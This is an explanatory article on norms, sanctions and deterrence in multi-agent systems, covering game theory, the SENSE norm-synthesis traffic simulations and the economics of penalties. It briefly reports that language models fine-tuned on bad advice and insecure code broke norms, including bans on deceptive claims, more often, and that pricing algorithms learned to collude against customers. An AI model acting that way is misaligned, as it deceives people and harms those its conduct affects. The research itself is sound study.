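# Sanctions and deterrence in norms for agents whose private goals conflict with the global goal

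## What are norms and sanctions, and when do private and global goals conflict?

A normative multi-agent system is a group of interacting software agents in which norms partly guide what each agent does. A norm is a rule about what agents ought or ought not to do in a given situation, and one that they are able to break. Someone may write it down in advance, or it may emerge from the agents' dealings with one another. A sanction is a penalty that an agent suffers because it broke a norm. (Some authors also speak of "positive sanctions" for compliance; the plainer word for those is rewards.)

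Sanctions matter most when private and global goals conflict. An agent's private goal is what it wants to achieve for itself. The global goal is the outcome wanted by the system's designer or by the group as a whole. For example, each agent fishing in a shared lake does better with a larger catch, but if all of them overfish, the stock may collapse and leave nothing for anyone.

The field took much of its vocabulary from older disciplines. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod defined norms by how people usually act and how often others punish them for acting differently. Computer scientists took up "social laws" for artificial agents in the 1990s, and Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2007) presented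 normative multi-agent systems as an application of sociological theory in computing. Researchers still dispute the definition of a norm. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a narrower definition for language models, under which a regularity in a group's behaviour counts as a norm only if the members' reactions to one another keep it in place and a similar group could have settled on a different one.

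### Cars at a junction

*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) gives a traffic example in which two cars reach a junction at the same time, one from the left and one from the right, and each can go or stop. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent's private goal. If both cars go, they collide and each gets 0. Otherwise, a car that goes gets 1 and a car that stops gets 0.7.

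Four norms are possible here: no restriction, give way to the car on your right, give way to the car on your left, and always give way. A driver needs other norms, such as keeping a distance from the car in front, for other situations, and the whole set of norms is a normative system.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. One car going while the other stops is an equilibrium. The car that goes would drop from 1 to 0.7 by stopping, and the car that stops would drop from 0.7 to 0 by going. Both cars stopping is safe but not an equilibrium, since either car could raise its payoff from 0.7 to 1 by going. A norm of always giving way would therefore prevent every collision, but each driver would gain by breaking it while the other obeyed.

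"Give way to the right" does not have this weakness. Suppose each car comes from the left half the time and from the right half the time. If everyone follows the norm, a car averages (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85. If all the others follow it, a car that never stops crashes every time it comes from the left and averages 0.5, while a car that always stops gets 0.7.

### Conventions and essential norms

The norm "give way to the right" more or less sustains itself once people follow it, but many norms do not. *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning* (Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, 2010) uses game theory to distinguish the two cases, building on the work of the sociologist James Coleman.

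A convention is a norm that each agent wants to follow provided the others do. The typical case is a pure coordination game. Villatoro Segura (2011), in *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies*, gives it these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

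If everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, the outcome is an equilibrium. The two are equally good, so history or chance can settle which one a society adopts. After that, anyone who deviates is worse off. Villatoro and colleagues conclude that conventions need no outside incentive, although one may speed up their adoption. The junction is a slightly less pure case because each driver would rather be the one who goes, but each still does better by following the give-way norm.

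An essential norm serves the group, but each agent would gain by breaking it. Its standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story of two arrested suspects who can each get off more lightly by testifying against the other:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 3. A norm of cooperation would help both players, but each would be tempted to break it while the other followed it.

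The same conflict arises in larger groups. In a public goods game, contributions benefit everyone, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. Villatoro and colleagues describe a version in which the common good is worth V to each member, each contributor gives up c, and one agent alone can produce a fraction p of the good. Contributing therefore changes an agent's own payoff by pV − c. If this is negative, the agent does better by holding back, whatever the others do. If V is greater than c, everyone still prefers full contribution to none. With V = 10, c = 4 and p = 0.1, an agent that contributes along with the rest gets 6, one that holds back while the rest contribute gets 9, and one that contributes alone loses 3.

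High-frequency trading is a real example of this conflict among algorithms. Trading firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, and Budish and colleagues modelled this contest in 2015 as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anagnou and Salge recount that a dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but microwave links soon made it obsolete by cutting the trip to 8.5. The profit opportunities remained, but capturing them required ever more speed. A firm that held back would have lost out to the first one that invested, and no firm could sanction another for being fast.

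### How norms spread

Agents rarely compute equilibria. They may copy whatever seems to work for others, or owners may replace agents that do badly. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the form that Morales and colleagues use,

F′ = F + F × (f − θ)

where F is the share of agents now using a strategy, f is the average payoff to those agents, θ is the average payoff in the whole population, and F′ is the share in the next round.

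In a population where 90 per cent of cars give way to the right and 10 per cent never give way, the junction payoffs above give the first group an average of 0.80, the second 0.45 and the whole population 0.765. The share of cars that never give way then becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.765), or about 6.9 per cent, and keeps falling. "Give way to the right" is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, a few agents using another norm cannot displace it. Formally, a norm is stable if it earns more against itself than any rival earns against it. If a rival ties with it, the norm is still stable if it earns more against that rival than the rival earns against itself.

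Defection is also evolutionarily stable, because among defectors a defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the same formula is applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma with half the population cooperating at the start, the share of cooperators drops to 12.5 per cent after one round and to about 0.2 per cent after two. Agents move towards the strategy that is earning more in each round, yet the average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.36 and then to about 1.01. An evolutionarily stable norm can therefore last without doing the group any good.

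### Regimentation, sanctions and internalisation

A designer who wants agents to follow an essential norm can try to make violations impossible, penalize violations, or get the agents to care about the norm itself.

Regimentation means making a violation technically impossible. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, a 2007 paper by Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum on electronic institutions (software environments with their own rules), gives the example of an electronic chessboard that does not allow illegal moves. The paper remarks that a regimented norm is just a fact to the agent. Online shops do something similar when they will not ship goods until the buyer has agreed to pay.

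Regimentation gives complete compliance, but it has drawbacks. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Regimentation also leaves no room for exceptions, such as the driver in *Governing Governance* (2017) who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. And it can slow down ordinary business. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that rules out damaged deliveries by having the courier wait while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms that it is in order.

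A sanction attaches a consequence to a violation but leaves the violation possible. Deterrence means preventing violations by making the expected penalty greater than the expected gain. The penalty is uncertain because violations can go unnoticed, and the detection probability is the chance that someone notices a violation and sanctions it. Enforcing a norm this way therefore requires further norms for detecting and sanctioning violations. In an example from Grossi and colleagues, inspired by Spain's organ transplant rules, the basic norm forbids using racial data to allocate organs, a second norm obliges inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a third imposes a fine on hospitals that break the basic norm.

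Inspectors can neglect their duties too, so the norms that govern them may also need enforcing. The problem is worse when ordinary agents bear the burden of enforcement, because each is tempted to enjoy its benefits while leaving the burden to others, which is called second-order free-riding. One proposed remedy is a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to sanction those who fail to sanction violators.

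A sanction can change what kind of game the agents are playing. Suppose that cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma take 3 points from anyone who defects against them, and that punishing loses them nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator now gets 2, less than the 3 available for cooperating. Two defectors still get 1 each, and neither gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri described in 2006 how norms can turn a game with a conflict of interest into a coordination game, and Anagnou and Salge draw on this account. In this version, the penalty protects existing cooperation but does not get a population of defectors to cooperate, because nobody in it punishes anyone.

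Sanctions work just as well for norms that outsiders oppose. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer price cuts with temporary price wars. For the sellers, this was successful cooperation backed by sanctions, but their customers paid more. Whether private and global goals conflict therefore depends on whose interests the global goal includes.

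The remaining route is internalisation, which in Villatoro Segura's sense means that an agent complies because the norm exists and it is willing to abide by it, without weighing the penalty. A programmer can write this disposition into an agent. Developers of language models try to instil it through training. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes training on human feedback as a kind of enforcement before the agent acts, in contrast to the monitors and fines of older agent systems.

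### Why open systems lean on sanctions

In an open system, outsiders supply the agents, which may have different owners and can come and go. Electronic commerce was once the usual example, but AI agents have made such systems far more common. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) cite MoltBook, a platform where people deploy personal agents that interact with one another, and marketing agents that compete for attention on social media.

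The platform's operator can still regiment some actions. In AMELI, a framework for electronic institutions, a "governor" program sits between each agent and the institution and lets only permitted actions through. But this works only if the designer can list the permitted actions in advance and recognise a forbidden one before it takes effect. A ban on deceptive product claims, one of the norms in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, is hard to regiment because posting a deceptive claim is technically the same action as posting an honest one.

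The designer has even less control over what the agents value. Grossi and colleagues point out that an institution can neither inspect nor modify its agents' internal states. A company may train its own model carefully, but that doesn't change other parties' agents. Ye and Steinhardt gave some copies of a language model extra training on bad advice and insecure code, and trained control copies on good advice and secure code. This material was unrelated to the tasks that followed, which were marketing, competing as chatbot services and managing a fishery. Both groups received the norms and an instruction to follow them, but the copies trained on the bad material broke the norms substantially more often in all three settings.

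In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti treat specifying sanctions as a crucial part of designing an open system, because compliance cannot be assumed. *Institutional AI* (2026) takes the same approach to present-day AI, proposing explicit rules, detection and sanctions that work the same way for rule-based programs and language models.

However, sanctions that operate identically may not have identical effects. A ban deters an agent only if exclusion hinders its goals, and Grossi and colleagues doubt that designers can find penalties that hurt every agent when the agents come from different developers. They expect probation, which works on people as a warning, to mean nothing to most software. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) notes that an agent may also leave and rejoin under a different identity, in which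 case a ban or a bad reputation does it very little harm.

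## Why can norms that suit every agent miss the global goal?

Agents adopt norms according to what each of them earns, and this can lead them away from what would be good for all of them. Some norms that serve the group, such as "give way to the right", do spread without help. Sanctions would be unnecessary if this were true of every norm that agents adopt by themselves.

### Defection spreads from any starting mix

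Suppose agents meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and a share c of them cooperates. A cooperator averages 3c points, and a defector averages 5c + (1 − c) = 4c + 1. A defector therefore averages c + 1 points more than a cooperator, which is at least one point whatever the value of c.

The population average θ in the replicator formula is 1 + 3c − c². Cooperators fall short of this average by 1 − c², so their share after one round is

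c′ = c − c(1 − c²) = c³

In a population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators, their share falls to 97 per cent after one round, then to 91, 76, 44 and 9 per cent, and to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. The average payoff falls in every round, from nearly 3 to nearly 1.

Cooperation collapses whichever formula is used, but the speed varies. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018) uses the variant F′ = F × f/θ, under which cooperators disappear more slowly, but the number of cooperators per defector still shrinks by at least 40 per cent a round. Cooperation lasts only if there are no defectors.

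Neither formula counts the harm an agent does to others. When an agent switches from cooperating to defecting, it gains 1 or 2 points and its partner loses 3 or 4, but the agent's own payoff reflects only the gain. If the partner is a cooperator, its loss even speeds up the decline by making cooperation look like a worse strategy.

### How SENSE generates norms

The 2018 article presents SENSE, a program that uses this kind of selection to design norms. Morales and colleagues described an earlier version in the 2017 preprint that contains the junction example. Both versions look for norms that agents will follow out of self-interest. SENSE builds on an older program called IRON, which kept any norm that worked well enough, so agents might later find a better one and switch.

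SENSE starts by simulating agents that have no norms. In the traffic experiments, cars cross a junction of two roads on a seven-by-seven grid. Each car sees only the cell to its left, the cell to its right and the two cells ahead. The designer supplies a test for conflicts, which here is whether two cars have collided. After a collision, the program goes back one time step and retrieves what each car involved could see and what it did.

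The program turns this information into a game. Each car's position becomes a role, such as "car on the left", and the game records the actions open to that role. The program has no built-in knowledge of traffic, so it treats any difference in what the cars saw, such as a third car at the same junction, as a new game.

If two cars collided because both went forward, SENSE next generates the four norms of the junction example as candidates and gives each to a quarter of the cars. If cars that are forbidden to go forward turn instead and still collide, SENSE adds norms that forbid turning as well.

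The cars then keep driving while the program records their payoffs under each combination of norms. It has to measure these because they depend on events outside the game. For example, a car that stops to give way may be hit from behind by one that did not keep its distance, and the give-way norm then scores 0 for that encounter. The preprint's version weights recent results more heavily. SENSE clears its records before each round of simulation, since the mix of norms has changed by then.

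Finally, the program applies the replicator formula to the norms. In an example from the preprint, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. The first norm averages 0.25 and the second 0.6, against a population average of 0.425. After one round, the share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50 to almost 59 per cent.

The cycle repeats until, in every game, one norm has displaced its rivals and the shares have stopped changing. Morales and colleagues call the result an evolutionarily stable normative system. It contains one norm for each game, all agents share it, and no agent could earn more by switching to an alternative. The simulated cars always obey whatever norm they carry. The model represents a driver who would break "give way to the right" as one who carries "never give way", so no driver would gain by breaking a stable norm.

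The designer's goal affects this procedure mainly through the test for conflicts, which selects the situations that get norms. The agents' own payoffs then determine which norms survive. The program also assumes that the cause of a conflict is in the step just before it. This works for collisions, but it would miss harm that builds up slowly, such as the decline of a fish stock over many seasons.

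### What the simulated cars adopted

The main experiments used the junction payoffs of 0, 0.7 and 1. The 2018 version added a third action, accelerating by two cells, which earned 0.35 if it avoided a collision. Each version went through 1,000 simulations and took 54 rounds on average to settle. The cars faced 64 different games in the preprint and 89 in the article, all of which fall into four types:

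| Situation | Morales and colleagues, 2017 | Morales and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars meet at a clear junction | 12 games: 49% give way to the right, 51% to the left | 17 games: 49% give way to the right, 51% to the left |
| Two cars meet at a blocked junction | 7 games: 100% both stop | 7 games: 100% both stop |
| A car follows another that may stop | 40 games: 90% stop, 10% go | 25 games: 100% stop |
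| A car queues behind a blockage | 5 games: 100% stop | 40 games: 100% stop |

At a clear junction, the cars always settled on one side giving way, and chance decided which side. Conventions should work this way, and here selection by private payoff produced what the designer wanted.

The results for a car following another are less consistent. The preprint's table swaps the 90 and 10 per cent figures, but its text and a later experiment both give 90 per cent for stopping. The article reports 100 per cent in its main experiment, but a later experiment with the same rewards gave at most 91 per cent. It seems safest to assume that cars usually, but not always, learned to keep their distance.

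### Why some cars took the risk

A following car cannot tell whether the car ahead is about to stop. If the chance that it will stop is q, going forward has an average payoff of 1 − q and stopping has a payoff of 0.7, so going forward is better whenever q is below 30 per cent. In a queue behind a blockage, a car that goes forward is certain or nearly certain to crash, and every simulation ended with cars that stop.

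The driver behind ignores the loss that a crash causes the car ahead. Suppose the car ahead stops a quarter of the time. The following car averages 0.75 by going forward instead of 0.7 by stopping, a gain of 0.05. But in each crash the car ahead loses the 0.7 it would have received for stopping safely, an average loss of 0.175. If the following driver had to count both cars' payoffs, going would be worthwhile only for risks below about 18 per cent. Between 18 and 30 per cent, the "go" norm benefits the car that uses it but leaves the pair worse off. These figures exclude the delay to other traffic from a wreck, which stays on the road for five time steps.

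Morales and colleagues tested this pressure from behind further in a second experiment, in which cars were aggressive as they approached the junction and calmer once they reached it. The reward was now 0.7 for accelerating and 0.35 for stopping. In all 1,000 simulations, following cars adopted a norm that let them go freely, so a car at a clear junction could no longer stop without risk from the car behind. Cars at the junction adopted norms that let one of two cars speed across ahead of the other. The car from the left went first in half the cases, and the car from the right in the other half.

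The outcome was stable and avoided collisions, but a road authority would be unlikely to have chosen it. It also shows why the norms have to evolve together. If the junction and the approach road had evolved norms separately, cars at the junction would have learned to stop while those behind them learned to keep going.

### Drivers who mind crashing too little or too much

Morales and colleagues also varied the reward for stopping from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 1,000 simulations at each step. If the reward for stopping is s, a driver at a clear junction faces these payoffs:

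| | The other car goes | The other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 0 | 1 |
| **Stop** | s | s |

When s is between 0 and 1, each driver's best choice depends on what the other does, so a norm about who gives way helps both. At the two extremes, the norm no longer influences what they do.

If s = 0, a driver who stops gets nothing, which is no better than crashing. Going weakly dominates stopping, because it earns the same if the other car goes and more if the other car stops. The simulated cars ended up with "never give way" norms and avoided no collisions. This was bad for the cars as well as the designer. Two cars that both go get 0 each, whereas a shared rule to give way to the right would have earned them 0.5 each on average, since each would have crossed first half the time.

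If s = 1, the dominance is reversed, because stopping always earns 1 and going earns 1 only if the other car stops. The cars adopted "give way always" at every junction, so they avoided all collisions but stood still indefinitely. Each car still received the highest payoff available. The designer also wanted cars to reach their destinations quickly, but they didn't, because no car's payoff depended on it.

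The results in between were better, though neither version got rid of collisions entirely:

| Reward for stopping | Morales and colleagues, 2017 | Morales and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of collisions avoided, after 286 rounds | 0%, after 278 rounds |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | up to 80%, after 281, 265 and 189 rounds | up to 82%, after 269, 262 and 185 rounds |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | up to 93% | up to 93%, after about 54 rounds |
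| 1 | 100%, with traffic at a standstill | 100%, with traffic at a standstill, after up to 237 rounds |

In the preprint, cars with low rewards of 0.1 to 0.3 settled on the best norm in at most 73 per cent of two-car games, even though the payoff table makes "give way to the right" stable for any s above 0 and below 1. The likely reason is that the norm's advantage is small. With s = 0.1, cars that all follow it average 0.55, and a car among them that never gives way averages 0.5. The norm also starts at a disadvantage. When each of the four norms has a quarter of the cars, "never give way" averages 0.5, against 0.3 for giving way to one side and 0.1 for always giving way.

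A still earlier version, the 2017 extended abstract *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems*, avoided the standstill. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues gave cars at a clear junction the payoffs of the s = 1 case, so a car got 1 for avoiding a collision whether it moved or not. But they also required a norm to be necessary, meaning that cars collided when they broke it. The cars broke norms 10 per cent of the time so that the program could check this.

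All 500 simulations produced norms that prevented collisions without needless stopping. In 67 per cent of them, the cars adopted the same set of norms for giving way to the right, and in 18 per cent they adopted the matching set for the left. The rest ended with slight variations on these. No car had a private reason to care whether its norm was necessary, so the designer supplied that criterion, which kept the traffic moving.

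### What the stability test can establish

Morales and colleagues tested whether their norms were stable. In both the preprint and the article, they ran 100 simulations of 400 rounds in which every car began with the same evolved normative system, and in each round they introduced mutants with different norms. The original system won in every simulation, including one that had produced 2,500 different mutant systems by round 200.

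In each round, the program picked 10 of the 100 cars and replaced a tenth of their norms at random, so in any one game it changed the norm of about one car in 100 per round. Mutants sometimes outnumbered unchanged cars, but a car counted as a mutant even if only a few of its 89 norms differed. To overturn "give way to the right", at least half the cars would have to give way to the left at the same time, and Morales and colleagues report that this never happened.

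So the test shows that the norms withstand small disturbances, but not whether they are good. A population of defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma would also pass it.

### The plan to add sanctions

Morales and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the preprint. Norms spread only if agents find them useful to themselves, so the method can predict which norms a population will accept but cannot produce norms for a global goal that the agents do not share. For example, cars will adopt norms against collisions only to the extent that avoiding collisions serves their own goals.

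The article makes the same point when it says that SENSE cannot yet synthesise essential norms. To fix this, both texts propose building sanctions into the method. A penalty for going out of turn would lower the payoff for doing so, which would give even drivers who do not mind a crash a reason to stop.

The plan got at least as far as a software design. The SENSE project's website describes a version that takes a list of possible sanctions as one of its inputs. Unlike earlier versions, it separates the agents' preferences over actions from a table that scores how good each outcome is for the policy maker. The program looks for norms that are stable given the agents' preferences and that score as high as possible in the policy maker's table. According to the site, a stable set may not exist. The site illustrates the design with cars at a junction and in a queue, but it gives no experimental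 results.

The European Union funded this work and keeps the project's records in its research database, CORDIS. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers June 2016 to June 2018, the team built a second version that needs no simulator because the designer describes each situation as a simple game. The team tried it on traffic and on drones and was still writing a journal paper about it. The report does not mention sanctions. CORDIS's *An evolutionary approach to automated norm synthesis for multi agent systems* lists five publications from the project: the extended abstract, the 2018 article, and three on how to choose norms, two of them on the basis of moral values. None presents a test of SENSE with sanctions.

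## How large must a sanction be to deter?

The right size for a sanction added to a program such as SENSE depends on how much an agent gains by breaking the norm and how reliably somebody notices the violation.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that breaking a norm earns an agent g more than complying with it. A violator suffers a sanction s with probability p, so it loses ps on average. Enforcers also make mistakes, and a compliant agent suffers the same sanction with probability e, an average loss of es. Breaking the norm therefore changes the agent's average payoff by g − ps + es. Compliance pays when this is negative, that is, when

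(p − e)s > g

If an agent gains 2 by violating a norm and enforcers catch every violation without making mistakes, any sanction above 2 deters. If they catch only half, the sanction must exceed 4. Bench-Capon likewise notes in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that a 50 per cent chance of detection calls for a fine about twice as large. If enforcers who catch half of violations also sanction 10 per cent of compliant agents, the sanction must exceed 5, and if they sanction 40 per cent, it must exceed 20. Once they sanction compliant agents as often as violators, no sanction deters, because complying no longer lowers the risk of a penalty.

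The condition depends on how much the agent gains from a violation, not on how much harm the violation does. A lucrative but nearly harmless violation may therefore need a larger sanction than a very damaging one that earns the violator little. The condition also assumes that agents know p and e and care only about their average payoff.

A reliable reward w for compliance reduces the sanction needed, because the condition becomes (p − e)s + w > g. Bench-Capon relays an argument that rewards may also take fewer resources to run, because agents must supply evidence that they complied and the authority does not have to look for violations.

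### Fining defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. An authority fines agents that defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and never fines cooperators, so e = 0. The average fine per defection is x = ps.

Without fines, defectors average c + 1 points more than cooperators, where c is the share of the population that cooperates. With a fine of x points, cooperators do better whenever c is less than x − 1.

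If x is below 1, defection still dominates. If x is between 1 and 2, cooperators do better than defectors while cooperators are rare and worse once they are common, so their share settles at x − 1. If x is above 2, cooperation dominates.

| Average fine x | Where the population settles | Average payoff after fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone defects | 1 |
| 0.9 | everyone defects | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | half cooperate | 1.5 |
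| 1.9 | 90% cooperate | 2.7 |
| above 2 | everyone cooperates | 3 |

A weak fine can be worse than none, because agents keep defecting and also pay the fine. In the mixed population, the average payoff is 3(x − 1), where x is the expected fine. This is more than the 1 point agents get without fines only if x is above 4/3, though agents do better if the authority returns the money to them. If the probability of detection is 25 per cent, the fine must exceed 8 for x to exceed 2.

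This authority also fines defectors who meet each other, so a large enough fine can start cooperation in a population of defectors. In the earlier example, penalties from cooperators alone could not do this.

How far a sanction exceeds the threshold can matter too. In *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues simulated agents that played this game and could penalise partners who defected. A penalty of 3 makes exploiting a cooperator only slightly worse than cooperating, while a penalty of 5 leaves the defector with nothing. The motivation to defect fell much more sharply with the penalty of 5. These agents adjusted their behaviour step by step as their payoffs changed, so a bigger difference in payoff changed their behaviour faster.

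### Fining drivers who do not stop

A second example is the earlier case of a car that follows another towards a junction, with a collision risk of q. If stopping earns r, the gain from going is 1 − q − r. If enforcers make no mistakes, the sanction must therefore exceed (1 − q − r)/p.

With q = 0.2, r = 0.7 and p = 0.25, the sanction must exceed 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. For a driver who gains nothing from stopping safely, r is 0 and the sanction must exceed 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, eight times as much. Such drivers never gave way in the simulations by Morales and colleagues.

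A designer who does not know what drivers value cannot tell which figure applies. Suppose r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. At this level of risk, 20 per cent of drivers stop without any sanction. A sanction of 0.4 raises the share to only 30 per cent, and one of 2 raises it to 70 per cent.

### Becker's case for rare but heavy penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, provided the economic model behind this reasoning. Gary Becker, an economist, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility, or satisfaction, from it than from using their time and resources in another way. An offender whose income is Y keeps all of it if nobody catches them and is left with Y − f after a punishment f. The expected utility of the offence is

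pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts income into utility. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about average income, the deterrent effect depends on the product pf alone.

Becker then asked which combination of p and f would be best for society. He measured the loss from crime as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of the punishments. For a fine, b is about 0, because somebody else receives the money. For imprisonment, b is greater than 1, because other people pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

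If offenders are risk neutral, an authority can halve the probability of a sanction, p, and double its size, f, without changing the number of offences, and it saves money on enforcement. It can repeat this until p is close to zero and f is very large. If an offender gains 2 from an offence, for example, checking 1 per cent of actions and imposing a sanction just above 200 deters as well as checking half of them and imposing a sanction just above 4, but needs only a fiftieth of the checks. Rare, large sanctions deter even better if offenders dislike risk, because the gamble itself puts them off.

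Becker saw reasons to stop short of this extreme. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders respond more to p than to f. In his model, this means offenders like risk, and the loss is then smallest at moderate values of p and f. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, and society may object to ruining a few offenders while the rest go free.

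He also qualified the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. The rule is right if the authority cannot change p, the probability of punishment. If the authority can choose both p and the severity, the best response to a more harmful offence is to increase both.

### Limited assets, mistakes and experience

An agent cannot lose more than it has. If the most it can lose is W, the detection probability has to exceed e + g/W, however harsh the stated penalty is. With a gain (g) of 2 and assets (W) of 20, the probability has to exceed 10 per cent even if enforcers make no mistakes (e = 0). For an agent that can rejoin under a new identity, W is only what it leaves behind. A limit on losses also makes it harder to grade penalties. If the penalty for a small violation already takes everything an agent has, the agent has no further reason to avoid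 a large one.

Mistakes also limit how far an authority can lower p, the chance that a violator is sanctioned. Lowering p is safe only if e, the chance that a compliant agent is sanctioned, falls with it. This may happen if all the mistakes come from the authority's own inspections, but not if they come from, say, false accusations by other agents. Suppose that e stays at 2 per cent and the gain from a violation is 2. When p is 25 per cent, a sanction of 9 is enough and a compliant agent loses 0.18 on average. When p is 3 per cent, the sanction must exceed 200 and a compliant agent loses more than 4 on average. That is more than mutual cooperation earns in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents that were free to leave would do so.

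Wrongful penalties may weaken deterrence even more among people. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) models people as loss-averse, meaning that a loss weighs more with them than an equal gain. A wrongful conviction is purely a loss, so in this model it weakens deterrence more than a wrongful acquittal does. The effect grows if people also give small probabilities too much weight.

*The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) tested unreliable punishment in a repeated public goods game with human players. As punishment became noisier, players contributed less and put more effort into punishing one another. Their gains were 45 per cent lower than those of a group whose punishments had no noise.

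Agents also learn very little from rare penalties. If each violation is penalised with probability p, an agent that breaks a norm n times avoids any penalty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, about 60 per cent of agents have never been penalised after 50 violations. If they judge by their own experience, breaking the norm seems to bring only gains. If p is 25 per cent, only about 6 per cent of agents remain unpenalised after ten violations.

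People seem to learn in a similar way. In experiments that repeatedly tempted participants to cheat, frequent inspections with small fines deterred cheating better than rare inspections with large fines, although the average penalty was the same. This was true even when the experimenters announced the fine's size beforehand. The difference disappeared when the rarer inspections were still moderately frequent.

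### What research on crime finds

*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews research on how the risk of punishment affects people's behaviour. It finds that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. *Deterrence*, a chapter in a multi-volume work on criminal justice reform, also reports far more research support for certainty than for severity.

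*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera data to follow more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70 per cent. A higher fine had little additional effect. Receiving a ticket seems to have changed drivers' beliefs about enforcement much more than the size of the fine did.

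Deterrence usually has a real but weak effect. In a 1993 study of drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Deterrence works better for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, than for crimes committed in the heat of the moment.

People can also be wrong about p. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences at first. Drivers then realised that the real risk of being caught was still low, and offending returned to its old level.

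Becker explained the greater effect of certainty by saying that offenders like risk. Another explanation is the informal consequences that *Deterrence* points to, such as other people's disapproval. An offender may face much of this just for being caught, whatever the official penalty. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour. If so, multiplying p by s is misleading when p is low, and an authority may do better to concentrate its checks. One that can check 10 per cent of all actions could instead check 40 per cent of those by the quarter of agents most likely to offend.

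Severity still matters. *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), a Cambridge University Press post whose two authors also wrote a book on deterrence, criticizes most research for overlooking how certainty, severity and speed interact. In the deterrence condition, for example, raising either p or s has no effect if the other is zero. But *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* lists 13 ways in which punishment may influence offending, and eight of them increase it.

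All this evidence is about people. If no sanctions are wrongful, a program that computes its average payoff from published values of p and s should respond equally to a doubling of either. A program that learns from its own record is more likely to resemble the speeding drivers, because a penalty can't affect it until it has received one.

### Why monitoring has to continue when nobody pays

If a sanction deters everyone, enforcers penalise agents only by mistake. Deterrence still depends on monitoring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of 10 with a detection probability p of 25 per cent gives an expected fine x of 2.5, and everyone cooperates. If the authority sees no violations and cuts its checks until p is 15 per cent, x drops to 1.5 and half the population eventually defects.

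An authority cannot rely on fines to pay for this monitoring, because successful deterrence brings in no money. Suppose that an inspector collects and keeps a fine s from each violator it catches, and that each check costs k. If a share v of agents is breaking the norm, checking pays only when v × s exceeds k. With full compliance the inspector stops checking, and violations return. The two sides are in equilibrium only when v = k/s and the probability of a check is p = g/s, where g is an agent's gain from breaking the norm. With g = 2, k = 1 and s = 8, an eighth of agents break the norm and the inspector checks a quarter of them. Doubling the fine halves both the share of violators and the rate of checking.

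*Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies*, a simulation study, found a similar pattern. With fines fixed at three increasing levels, violation rates kept fluctuating around 38, 30 and 25 per cent respectively, and enforcement rates around 83, 63 and 50 per cent.

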